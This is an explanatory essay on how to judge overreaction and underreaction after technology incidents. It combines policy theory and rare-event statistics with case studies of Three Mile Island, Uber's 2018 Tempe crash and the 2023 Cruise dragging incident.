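# Overreaction and underreaction after technology incidents as a guide for AI policy

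## What does it mean to overreact or underreact to a technology incident?

When a technology harms someone, its maker and the authorities have to decide whether to stop it, restrict it or leave it in use. Their decisions vary widely. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and by the end of the month Cruise had halted its whole driverless fleet across the United States. Between 2019 and 2023 Detroit police wrongly arrested three people after face recognition software had matched them to pictures of a suspect, and the police followed much the same practice each time. Calling the first response an overreaction or the second an underreaction implies that a better-proportioned response was available, and working out what it would have been takes some effort.

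### Terms

An incident is an event in which a technology causes harm, or breaks a limit meant to prevent harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a car running a red light at an empty crossing. A freeze is a temporary halt to the use or sale of a technology, which a government may order or a company may choose. A ban is a prohibition with no set end date.

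Exposure is the amount of use over which you count incidents, such as miles driven or searches run. Counts can easily mislead without it. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Techdirt's *Pedestrian Deaths By Car In Phoenix Area Last Week* compared that death with the area's total for the week, which was 11. But ordinary cars around Phoenix drive far more miles in a week than a test fleet does, so ten deaths involving ordinary cars and one involving a test car don't show which kind of car is more dangerous.

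The political scientist Moshe Maor has done the most to define "overreaction" and "underreaction". *Policy overreaction* (Maor, 2012) covers policies that do too much or come too soon, and builds on the finding that many people trust their own intuitions too much. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (Maor, 2019) defines an overreaction as a policy that imposes social costs, objective or perceived, without offsetting benefits. *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction* (Maor, 2014) defines underreaction as policymakers' failure to respond when a risk or an opportunity grows, or a response that is consistently too slow or too weak.

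The 2014 paper also gives a test. Take the benefits of the policy that the government actually adopted and subtract its costs, to get the actual net utility, NetU(A). Do the same for a timely and sufficient response that the government could have made instead, to get the counterfactual net utility, NetU(C). The policy is an underreaction if

NetU(A) − NetU(C) < 0.

Maor adds in a footnote that the same formula fits overreaction. The inequality therefore identifies a disproportionate response but not whether it was an overreaction or an underreaction, which depends on whether the better alternative was weaker or stronger than the policy adopted.

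Policymakers can underreact even when they understand the risk. Maor classifies underreactions by whether policymakers estimated the risk correctly and whether the main obstacle was inside or outside their own organisation. Officials who see the risk clearly take small steps in the right direction if the obstacle is internal ("directed" underreaction), and give way to it if it is external, such as the fear of legal liability ("forced"). Officials who underestimate the risk make a show of change if their own routines hold them back ("symbolic"), and do nothing if outside constraints dominate.

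### Judging by what people knew

Maor's test compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. To judge a decision fairly, the test has to compare expectations formed at the time instead of outcomes. An overreaction is a response whose expected downsides outweigh the harm it was likely to prevent, given what people knew when they chose it. An underreaction is a response that is absent, late or too weak when, given the same knowledge, a stronger one could be expected to do more good than harm.

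The amendment is needed because outcomes are poor evidence of whether a decision was good. After a disaster, people remember the warnings that preceded it, forget the many similar warnings that came to nothing, and overestimate how foreseeable the disaster was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. After a precaution, people tend to underestimate the danger instead. Suppose a 2% chance of some catastrophe is enough to justify a freeze. In 98 of 100 such cases, the catastrophe would not have happened even without the freeze. Critics will be able to point out each time, correctly, that nothing happened, even though all 100 freezes were the right decision.

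"What people knew" has to include what they could easily have found out. A regulator that never asked for crash reports cannot use its lack of them as an excuse. The parties also know different things, so a company that has seen its own test results may be underreacting while the regulator, acting on less information, is responding sensibly.

### A decision rule

The definitions come down to a short piece of arithmetic. A measure is worth taking when

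p × e × H > C,

where p is the probability that the harm will occur without the measure, e is the share of that harm which the measure would avert, H is the size of the harm, and C is the cost of the measure. C includes the benefits lost while the technology is out of use, which are easy to overlook because the people who would have enjoyed them seldom know who they are.

Suppose the harm H is 1,000 units and a freeze would avert half of it (e = 0.5) at a cost of 4 units. The freeze is justified when p exceeds 4 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 0.8%. Before any incident, experts put p at 0.2%, so a freeze would be an overreaction. An incident then raises p to 2%, which justifies the freeze. Some weeks later, an investigation lowers p to 0.5%, and the freeze is no longer justified, even though the harm still seems two and a half times as likely as it did before the incident.

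In practice, policymakers can usually choose among several measures. A milder restriction, such as a lower speed limit for the fleet, might avert a fifth of the harm and cost 0.5. The table shows the expected harm averted by each measure, minus its cost.

| Stage | p | Freeze | Milder restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 0.2% | 1 − 4 = −3 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| After the incident | 2% | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
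| After the investigation | 0.5% | 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

The best course here is to do nothing, then freeze, then replace the freeze with the milder restriction. After the investigation, keeping the freeze would be an overreaction, even though it was the right measure a few weeks earlier, and lifting it without a replacement would be an underreaction. At each stage, C should include only losses still to come, because no later decision can recover the money and benefits already lost to the freeze.

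The rule requires a value for p, and most disputes after an incident are about that value. Bayes' theorem determines how far evidence should move it. For p to rise from 0.2% to 2%, the incident must be about ten times as likely if the harm is coming as if it is not. For p to fall back to 0.5%, the investigators' findings must be about four times as likely if the harm is not coming as if it is. Whether a single incident can be such strong evidence is partly a statistical question.

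### How little one event reveals about a rate

Uber's programme had covered only "a few million miles" when its car killed the pedestrian in Tempe, according to Streetsblog's *If Self-Driving Cars Aren't Safer Than Human Drivers* (2018). If the total was 3 million, that is a rate of 33 deaths per 100 million miles. The rate for all US traffic, nearly all of it human drivers, was 1.14 in 2018, so on the face of it the test cars were about thirty times as deadly as people. The national rate was 1.10 in 2025, based on figures in the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, and 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

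A death rate estimated from a single death has a very wide error margin. Statisticians usually model counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, and McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives exact 95% limits of 0.0253 and 5.5716 for the expected number of events when one has been observed. Over 3 million miles, that is roughly 0.8 to 186 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet could be anywhere from somewhat safer than human drivers to some 160 times as deadly. At 4 million miles, the range is still 0.6 to 139.

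The death did carry some information about the fleet's safety. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had only about a 3.4% chance of killing anyone in its first 3 million miles. A fleet ten times as dangerous as human drivers would also be about seven times as likely to cause one death over that distance as a fleet that matched them. That is a sizable shift in the odds, though smaller than the tenfold shift in the worked example.

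The result also depends on the statistical method. Cook's *First time seeing a rare event* starts from a vague prior distribution and gets a 95% interval of 0.1/N to 4.7/N after one event in N trials. For 3 million miles, the lower end is about 3 per 100 million, which is above the human rate, whereas the exact Poisson interval includes that rate. If a verdict of "worse than human drivers" depends on which method a statistician chooses, there are too few data to support it. Cook also compares the interval with the one from before the event and finds it only about 50% wider, even though the best estimate has risen from zero to 1/N. The first incident therefore changes the best estimate much more than it changes the uncertainty around it.

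A clean record is equally weak evidence. If nothing has gone wrong in n trials, the upper 95% bound on the risk is about 3/n, though this bound is a poor estimate of the risk itself. This is called the rule of three. It holds because a risk of r per trial produces n clean trials with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, and setting that equal to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. (The McMaster table has 3.69 in place of 3 for zero events because it divides the 5% between two tails.) *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommended the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise call a technique safe because it had not yet harmed any of their patients. Drug regulators also use it, though *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is.

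*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the 2013 rate for human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating such a rate to within 20% would take them 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Google's cars had driven some 1.3 million miles by 2015 with no deaths. By the rule of three, that record shows with 95% confidence only that their death rate was below about 230 per 100 million miles. The week after the Tempe crash, Techdirt wrote that self-driving cars had proven remarkably safe over millions of miles. As far as deaths go, that claim had no better statistical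 support than the alarm Techdirt was responding to.

More common events are easier to measure. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million trouble-free miles could establish an acceptable rate of injuries or crashes. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, now publishes such comparisons with error bars, and reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark, or 841 fewer. Chance is no longer the main concern with numbers that large, but the choice of benchmark may be. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers in December 2025, one participant listed ways a company can pick a flattering baseline, such as comparing its own low-risk driving with an average that includes high-risk conditions. The same engineer noted that every software update may invalidate the driving experience gathered before it.

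### Why the cause often matters more than the count

The cars in a fleet run the same software, so a fault behind one crash is probably present in all of them, and a correction can remove it from all of them. How much a single death should raise p therefore depends on its cause. If investigators find that the car failed to recognise a person walking a bicycle across a dark road, every car in the fleet would fail the same way in the same situation, and p is high however many miles the fleet had driven without a crash. If they find that a pedestrian stepped out too late for any driver to stop, the death adds almost nothing to p.

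Some of this evidence can arrive early. Within days of the Tempe crash, Streetsblog reported that neither the car nor its backup driver had braked significantly before the impact. This suggested that two safeguards had failed together, which was a stronger reason for a halt than any rate computed from a single death.

Evidence from before the crash also counts. Another participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected that the RAND calculation treats a car as if its mileage were all anyone knew about it. Companies take many precautions before they build a vehicle, so the better question is how much the miles add to the confidence people already had. The objection is fair, but it most helps a company whose earlier safety work outsiders can inspect. It also strengthens the case for a short freeze after a serious incident whose cause is unknown. Finding the cause may take weeks, while establishing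 the rate could take years of driving, and C is small for a freeze of a few weeks.

### Where the rule runs out

People disagree about H, sometimes by so much that the other terms hardly matter. If one adviser puts the harm at 1,000 and another at 1,000,000, the threshold for the freeze in the example falls from 0.8% to 0.0008%. The two may agree on every fact about the incident, make no mistakes in the arithmetic, and still call each other reckless and hysterical.

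The rule also adds up costs and harms without regard to who bears them, so a positive total doesn't show that the outcome is fair. A robotaxi fleet might reduce road deaths overall while moving some of the remaining risk from passengers to pedestrians, who never chose to ride. Engineers call this risk transfer, and *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* lists it among the objections to simple crash statistics. During a freeze, the company and its customers bear the burden of protecting other people.

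Not everyone accepts that all harms belong in one sum. Someone who thinks the police may not jail a person on the basis of a software match will not be swayed by how many burglaries the software has solved. They believe the arrest violates a right, and no value of C makes it acceptable to them. They object to the trade itself, so giving H an enormous value would misdescribe their view.

Maor treats overreaction as both an objective fact and a matter of interpretation, so the definitions count perceived costs and benefits as well as objective ones. Maor's later paper, *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (2019), argues that political leaders sometimes choose disproportionate responses on purpose, whereas scholars have tended to class them as errors or accidents. A minister may order a freeze that fails the test on safety grounds because it calms the public, or may avoid angering a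 powerful industry by not ordering a freeze that passes. The rule can establish that such a measure costs more than the harm it averts, or that a stronger one was justified, but not that anyone miscalculated.

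## Why do a few incidents change policy while most do not?

Officials receive far more reports of problems than they have time to act on, so most incidents get no response. Few governments weigh expected harms against costs when they hear of an incident. An incident changes the law only if it catches officials' attention when somebody has a workable proposal and enough politicians want to vote for it. Political scientists have studied these conditions since the 1970s, mostly in the United States. Psychologists have studied why some accidents frighten people more than others that kill far more.

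### Problems, proposals and politics

The best-known account comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on US federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (Kingdon, 1984) describes three largely independent streams of activity. In the problem stream, officials learn of a problem through statistics, complaints about an existing programme or a crisis. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years before anyone asks for them. In the politics stream, elections and shifts in the national mood change what politicians will support. A major change becomes likely when the three streams come together, which Kingdon calls a policy window. Someone usually has to join them, and that person has often spent years looking for a problem to attach a favourite proposal to.

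An accident mostly affects the problem stream. It leads to little change if nobody has a proposal ready, or if the party in power dislikes the proposals on offer. Kingdon found that a crisis seldom puts a subject on the agenda by itself, and more often reinforces a worry officials already had. Policy windows also close quickly, sometimes because officials have acted and feel they have dealt with the matter. Two identical accidents a year apart can therefore have different results. The law that follows may also fit the accident poorly, because its drafters had something else in mind.

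In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare events that do visible harm or suggest worse to come, and that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States, using congressional hearings and news coverage to measure attention, and found that their effects differed between policy fields. Organised groups of seismologists and engineers used each earthquake to press for research and better building standards. Hurricanes had no comparable lobby, and the hearings after them dealt mainly with relief. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Supporters and opponents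 of nuclear power were already divided when accidents happened, and because radiation is invisible, they could dispute whether it had hurt anyone.

Public attention also fades, in a pattern that the economist Anthony Downs described in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first only experts worry about a problem, even though it may be at its worst. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that the government can solve it. People lose enthusiasm as they realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the harm. The issue then gets little attention for a long time, though it occasionally returns to the news. The agencies and programmes set up during the alarm usually survive.

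*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared this cycle with the history of US federal organisations and found that organisational activity peaked during or just after the period of greatest public concern. If that holds for technology, governments do most of their institution-building before the public has recognised the costs.

### How delay produces both errors

Windows and cycles explain the timing of change better than its size. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner offer a single explanation for long inaction and sudden large responses: making a decision is costly. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, begin with an ideal government that collects every sign of trouble, weights each by its relevance and reliability, and adjusts policy in proportion to the total. If S is the strength of the combined signal and R the response,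 then

R = bS,

where b is a constant.

Decision makers tend to focus on one or two indicators and neglect the others until they no longer can. Jones and Baumgartner give the example of Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees. Policymakers had plenty of information about problems there but treated it as irrelevant until the press published photographs.

Institutions add to the delay. Jones and Baumgartner list four kinds of cost:

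- decision costs, such as bargaining and getting past people with a veto
- transaction costs, which arise in carrying out an agreement
- information costs, the effort of finding things out
- cognitive costs, which arise because people fail to notice that they have a decision to make

Jones and Baumgartner argue that these costs fall as the signal grows. Opponents who would have blocked a modest reform may stand aside during a crisis, or join its supporters and demand more. Fixed costs would subtract a constant from the response, so weak signals would produce nothing and stronger ones a somewhat smaller response than in the ideal case. To model falling costs, Jones and Baumgartner cube the signal, so that R = bS³. With b = 1, a signal of 0.5 gets a response of only 0.125, while a signal of 2 gets a response of 8. They acknowledge that the cube is an arbitrary choice, but any curve that starts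 flat and then steepens enough will produce too little response to weak signals and too much to strong ones.

Warnings that officials ignore can also pile up. Suppose that each month brings an incident carrying one unit of warning, and that an institution acts only when the backlog passes five units, then responds to all of it. It does nothing for five months and responds with six units in the sixth. That response looks six times too large for that month's incident, but it equals the total warnings over the half-year. The institution's mistake was to wait, which left one unit unanswered after the first month, two after the second and so on up to five. This adds up to 15 unit-months of risk that prompt responses would have avoided.

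So a response can be far out of proportion to the incident that triggered it and still be the right size for the accumulated evidence. In the first five months, the institution clearly underreacts. In the sixth, it overreacts only if it does more than the whole backlog justifies, for example by responding with nine units instead of six.

Jones and Baumgartner simulated a similar process for a million periods, with random signals in place of the steady monthly warning. A user can set the threshold, how much of a weaker signal still gets through, and any amplification of the response. With the threshold at one standard deviation, the system responds to about a third of its signals. Raising the threshold, or letting less through below it, makes calm periods longer and jumps rarer and larger. With no friction, responses follow the signals exactly.

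In the simulation, a backlog can also shrink when a later signal in the opposite direction cancels part of it. Some problems resolve on their own, and an institution that responded immediately to every warning would use a lot of resources on false alarms. Friction is most harmful when the warnings are accurate and all point the same way.

### The evidence from public budgets

Budgets are convenient for testing this theory because governments revise them every year and record them in numbers. If officials made small adjustments in response to the sum of many separate pressures, the yearly changes should form a bell curve, or normal distribution. If they mostly ignored those pressures and occasionally made very large changes, there should be far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones, and more enormous ones than in a bell curve. Statisticians measure this difference with kurtosis, which is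 3 for a normal distribution and higher for one with a sharp peak and fat tails.

Jones and Baumgartner studied annual inflation-adjusted percentage changes in US federal budget authority from 1947 to 2003, using the budget office's detailed spending categories. The typical category grew by about 4% a year. Most changes were clustered around the centre of the distribution, but a few categories grew so much in a single year that the standard deviation of the raw figures was 343%. Other researchers have found the same pattern in the budgets of American cities, Danish local governments, Texas school districts, and the national governments of Britain and Germany. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, combined data from Europe and North America and found the pattern under both presidential and parliamentary systems.

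The shape of the distribution alone doesn't prove that friction is the cause. Budgets may simply follow a world that is mostly calm and occasionally catastrophic. Jones and Baumgartner reply that a sum of many pressures tends towards a bell curve even if the separate pressures do not. They combined five random indicators with non-normal distributions, weighted them equally, and got a kurtosis of 2.94, close to normal. When they gave one indicator 80% of the weight, as a government fixated on a single measure might, kurtosis rose to 5.65. Their argument holds only if no single pressure is much larger than the others. A major war can outweigh every other pressure on a budget, so some of the largest jumps may have been proportionate.

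Comparisons between stages of the policy process are better evidence for friction. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) examined several decades of government activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, and found that friction increased at later stages in all three countries. Outside events can't easily explain that increase, since they are the same for every stage.

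Researchers still argue about the statistics. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) warned that a popular kind of graph can mislead people who are looking for an exact mathematical law in budget data, and Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a debate over how to measure the fatness of the tails. More importantly for technology policy, in the simulation that Jones and Baumgartner compared with the US figures, friction alone produced a lower peak and thinner tails than the real budgets had. They suspect this is because the simulation left out cognitive costs and the feedback by which people's reactions encourage further reactions. Friction can explain why a government catches up late, but it isn't enough to explain why one overshoots.

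### How alarm spreads

Part of the explanation is psychological. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This shortcut is reasonable when time is short, but it makes vivid accidents seem more likely than dull ones.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) combines the habit of judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind with two ways people influence each other. In an informational cascade, someone who knows little about a chemical may believe it is dangerous because the neighbours seem to believe so, which makes the belief look better supported to the next person. In a reputational cascade, people who privately doubt the danger keep quiet, or even join in, because they would lose their neighbours' approval if they dissented. As more people talk about the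 danger, examples come to mind more easily, and the fear grows. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade, and the activists, companies or officials who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs".

Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a dump containing more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found carcinogens in basements, at levels it did not consider threatening. A resident, Lois Gibbs, organised protests, and the press reported residents' fears in detail. People who questioned the alarming health data risked being accused of a cover-up. New York's governor, Hugh Carey, who faced a close election, agreed to relocate 239 families, and in May 1980 President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more. Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste sites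 that year and had allocated $13.6 billion to the problem by 1994. The EPA had begun drafting such a law before the scandal, so the proposal was ready when there was a chance to pass it.

Kuran and Sunstein count Love Canal as a costly error, since later studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents. Those studies came out in 1982 or later, so Carter could not have known their results. But a panel of experts that Carey set up in early 1980 had endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, and its conclusion made no appreciable difference. This is better evidence of an overreaction than the later studies are.

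Cascades can also do good. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often force governments to face problems they have neglected for years. Reputational pressure can instead keep people quiet about a real danger, for instance in a town that depends on one factory.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) object to Sunstein's wider approach to risk on different grounds. In *Fear of Democracy*, they argue that disputes about risk are partly disputes about how people want to live, and that expert cost-benefit analysis can hide this. This seems right about many controversies, though their argument can't settle whether a particular chemical causes cancer.

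### What an accident tells people about a technology

A train crash may kill dozens of people without turning the public against railways, while a small leak at a nuclear plant can start a national argument. The psychologist Paul Slovic explained in *Perception of risk* (1987) that people treat an accident as a signal about the whole technology, and that the signal is strongest when the technology is unfamiliar and dreaded. When Slovic asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, college students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, ahead of smoking and driving, while experts put it twentieth (Los Angeles Times, 1994).

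Some of that difference comes from people not knowing the statistics, but the idea of a signal is sound. Railways have run for so long that one more crash barely changes anyone's estimate of their safety. A new technology has a short record, and its first serious accident can reveal a fault that nobody had thought of. Such an accident should change a sensible person's opinion more than a railway crash does, even if fewer people died in it.

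*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) describes how signals about a risk change as they pass through society. Scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends each pass on part of what they hear, and may strengthen or weaken the signal. Heavy coverage, public disputes between experts, dramatic presentation and words with frightening associations tend to strengthen it. This filtering can start inside the regulator. When the EPA assessed the pesticide EDB in 1984, the public was worried about EDB in food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on those two sources of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was another significant one.

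The effects can spread to people who had nothing to do with the accident. After Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, French producers at first welcomed their rival's trouble, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. The same process can work in reverse, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Radon gas in houses, smoking and driving without a seat belt worried people much less than the evidence warranted. The deaths from these risks are familiar and scattered, and no single death seems to reveal anything new.

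### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures, design flaws and operator mistakes caused a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania to partially melt down. It remains the most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

The accident at Three Mile Island produced a very large response, although a similar near miss before it had produced almost none. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling water. That reactor was running at low power and came to no serious harm. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send plants clearer instructions, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not received them when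 their own valve stuck open and they made the same mistake.

The Three Mile Island accident did little physical harm. *Radiation Exposure & Dosimetry at Three Mile Island Accident* quotes NRC figures that put the average dose to the roughly 2 million people in the area at about 1 millirem. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem, and natural radiation in the area gives 100 to 125 a year, so the average dose was equivalent to three or four days of natural radiation. Even at the edge of the site, nobody would have received more than 100 millirem. The NRC found no detectable effects on the health of workers or the public. The main effect was mental distress, which was mostly short-lived. Reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days had made it worse.

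The consequences for the industry were much larger. The NRC supervised plants more strictly and changed its requirements for operator training, emergency planning, radiation protection and the design of controls that people have to use under pressure. Kasperson and colleagues also list the near-ruin of the plant's owner, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and greater public opposition to nuclear power. By 1980, 63% of Americans were opposed to nuclear power and 28% were willing to accept it, though the Los Angeles Times notes that opinion had been turning against it throughout the 1970s, so the accident was not the only cause.

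The accident caused no casualties, but it was evidence about the chance of a much worse one, so the response wasn't necessarily an overreaction. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which the NRC had sponsored, estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by 1979, so the estimate implied only about a 2.5% chance of a meltdown by then. One meltdown can't establish the true rate, but it was a good reason to suspect that the estimate was too low. The new training and control-room rules also dealt directly with what had gone wrong. The NRC credits them and its other changes with making reactors significantly safer, though it is not a neutral judge of its own reforms.

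Other parts of the response are harder to defend. Operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although Kasperson and colleagues point out that shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest phases of operation. Opposition to nuclear power spread to every reactor, whatever its design or the skill of its staff. Where utilities burned coal instead, the harms included illness and deaths from air pollution, which few people would connect to Three Mile Island. The same accident led to some well-aimed reforms and some responses that probably did more harm than good, so a single judgment of the whole reaction would be misleading.

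### Explaining and predicting

These theories are much better at explaining past policy changes than at predicting what will happen after the next accident. Kasperson and colleagues left open whether a theory of amplification could ever predict particular public responses. Jones and Baumgartner accept a similar limit in *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory*. They expect long stability broken by bursts of change across a political system, but can't foresee when a given policy will change or in what direction. Once the outcome is known, it is easy to find a window that opened or a backlog that grew too large. The threshold of five in the worked example is an assumption, and nobody has measured the threshold of a real legislature for a real technology.

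The term "focusing event" is especially easy to misuse. If people apply it only to events that changed policy, then focusing events change policy by definition. Birkland tried to avoid this by identifying *potential* focusing events from features anyone can see at the time, such as suddenness and visible harm, and then checking what followed. This makes the theory falsifiable, and the weak response to hurricanes shows that suddenness and damage are not enough to change policy.

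Histories that work backwards from existing rules have a related weakness, because they leave out the accidents that led to no rule. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, traces car and aviation rules to earlier accidents and expects AI regulation to develop in the same way. The connections are real, but the method has this gap, and one of Lupo's examples also had no focusing event. By 1966 about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads, and the toll helped to shift attention from preventing every collision to building cars that protect people when they crash. Those deaths had accumulated for decades, mostly a few at a time, in crashes that hardly anyone beyond the victims' families remembered.

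## Why did one robotaxi crash ground a whole fleet while years of Tesla Autopilot crashes changed little?

On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. On 23 March a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. Tesla kept selling Autopilot and owners kept using it. Similarly, in October 2023 California suspended Cruise's driverless taxis three weeks after a single crash, while a federal investigation of Autopilot was in its third year.

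The law explains much of the difference. A company needs a permit to run driverless cars in California, and the state can suspend that permit immediately. Tesla sells its cars to the public, and the federal government has to show that a car is defective before it can force a recall. But Uber's cars also stopped in Arizona in 2018, when the state had no testing permits to suspend. The response also depended on what the authorities learned after each crash and whether they could trust the company that told them.

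### Uber in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. The fullest account of the Tempe crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's driving software, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. It was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then repeatedly reclassified her.

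| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
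| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then it was too late to prevent it, so the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, 0.2 seconds before the impact.

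The car had plenty of room to stop. The radar detected the woman some 350 feet away, and stopping from 44 mph takes about 135 feet within the software's braking limits. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have saved her, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of her walk across the road with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

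The employee behind the wheel was streaming a television show on a phone. She had spent about a third of the drive looking down and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, after prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber.

The investigators were nearly as critical of Uber. People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. Uber made this more likely in autumn 2017 when it cut the crew of each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at its drivers but seldom checked the footage, even though those checks had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in under a year. It also had no safety division.

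Uber stopped its tests in every city on 19 March. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state a week later, on 26 March, so in practice the order prevented an early restart. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May and resumed testing in Pittsburgh on 20 December, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Each car had two employees inside, a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

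This freeze is easy to defend because the fault was probably in every car Uber was testing. The cars had carried no passengers since November 2017, so nobody lost a ride, and Uber bore the losses in wages and delayed development.

Arizona's wider response was much weaker. The governor suspended one company's testing but left in place the rules that had let it test as it liked. When the NTSB finished its report 20 months later, the state still had no process for reviewing a company's safety plans before testing begins.

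### Cruise in San Francisco

General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Later that month, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes the crash. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and she fell into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 mph before it stopped again. Cruise's software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which pulling over would have been sensible.

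Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day and showed them video from the car. According to the DMV, the video ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that it had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the complete video and received it on 13 October.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit with immediate effect, on the grounds that its cars were not safe for the public, because this one had moved with a person trapped beneath it, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. If Cruise asked for a hearing, the DMV would have to provide one within 21 days, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. Cruise also lost its permit for driverless testing, as the California Assembly Transportation Committee notes, but it could still test with a driver. On 26 October it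 halted its driverless cars across the United States, and in November it recalled all 950 of its cars to correct the software.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told regulators, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the state's Public Utilities Commission. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise staff had played the full video in the meetings, or tried to, and had planned to let it "speak for itself". A poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly in three of the meetings. Cruise's leaders had been preoccupied with correcting press reports that their car had hit the woman first.

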